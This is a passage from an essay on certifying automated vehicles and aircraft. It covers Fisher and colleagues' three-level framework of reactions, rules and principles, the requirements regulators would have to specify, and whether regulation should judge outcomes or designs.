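| Reactions: rapid responses to the surroundings | Autopilot | Holding a speed, braking at the ordered rate | Proofs about motion, track tests |
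| Rules: what to do in normal situations | Rules of the Air | Overtaking on the right, accelerating only if "safe" | Model checking |
| Principles: what to do when no rule fits or a rule should give way | Airmanship | Entering a closed, empty lane to avoid a stopped lorry | Proof that the module follows its ranking, and public scrutiny of the ranking |

This division separates ordinary rule-following from decisions about when to break a rule, unlike the layered car's division into hardware, control and decisions. Fisher and colleagues call it a framework, not an architecture, because the software need not have the same three parts. An assessor could therefore sort the tests of an end-to-end car by level, but a single network would have no separate rule-following component to prove anything about.

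The framework depends on regulators specifying much more than they do now. Existing rules rely on trained pilots and drivers to behave professionally, without defining what that means. Fisher and colleagues want regulators to state which rules a system must obey, what overall result it should achieve, what it must never do and how much work it must handle. Without a minimum workload, an automated air traffic controller could prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft.

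They suggest finding the missing requirements by studying how people qualify for the same job. British agencies have begun something similar by adapting driving examiners' framework into a list of competencies for automated vehicles. Human qualifications are a sensible source of requirements but a poor guide to how much testing is enough, because an examiner who watches a person drive for less than an hour can assume that the person also recognises a child, a flood or a fallen tree, while software needs separate evidence for each of those abilities.

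### Judging outcomes or designs

Many people would rather have regulators set the required level of safety and let manufacturers choose the design. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American vehicle administrators, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. One good reason for this approach is that passengers care whether the car crashes, not whether it contains a module with beliefs. A rule requiring such a module in 2016 might also have kept a safer design off the road, and regulators are unlikely to know better than engineers which design will work best.

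The main difficulty is that regulators must decide whether to authorise a vehicle before crash statistics are available, and early fleets will be too small to give significant results. The British government decided against a numerical target partly for these reasons. Before release, a regulator has to rely on tests and on an argument that they are representative. That argument inevitably involves the design, because the reasons to trust a test of a fixed program differ from the reasons to trust a test of a trained network.

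Crash totals also can't show why a system acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues think certification sometimes has to consider this, as in their example of two cars that speed for different reasons.

These replies justify asking how a system works, but not requiring a particular architecture. A regulator could instead require manufacturers to reproduce any serious failure from recorded data, identify its cause and show that a correction removes it. A layered car's log of beliefs and plans would make this easier. The developer of an end-to-end car could replay the recording with parts of the scene changed, but would have to convince the regulator that the result revealed the cause.
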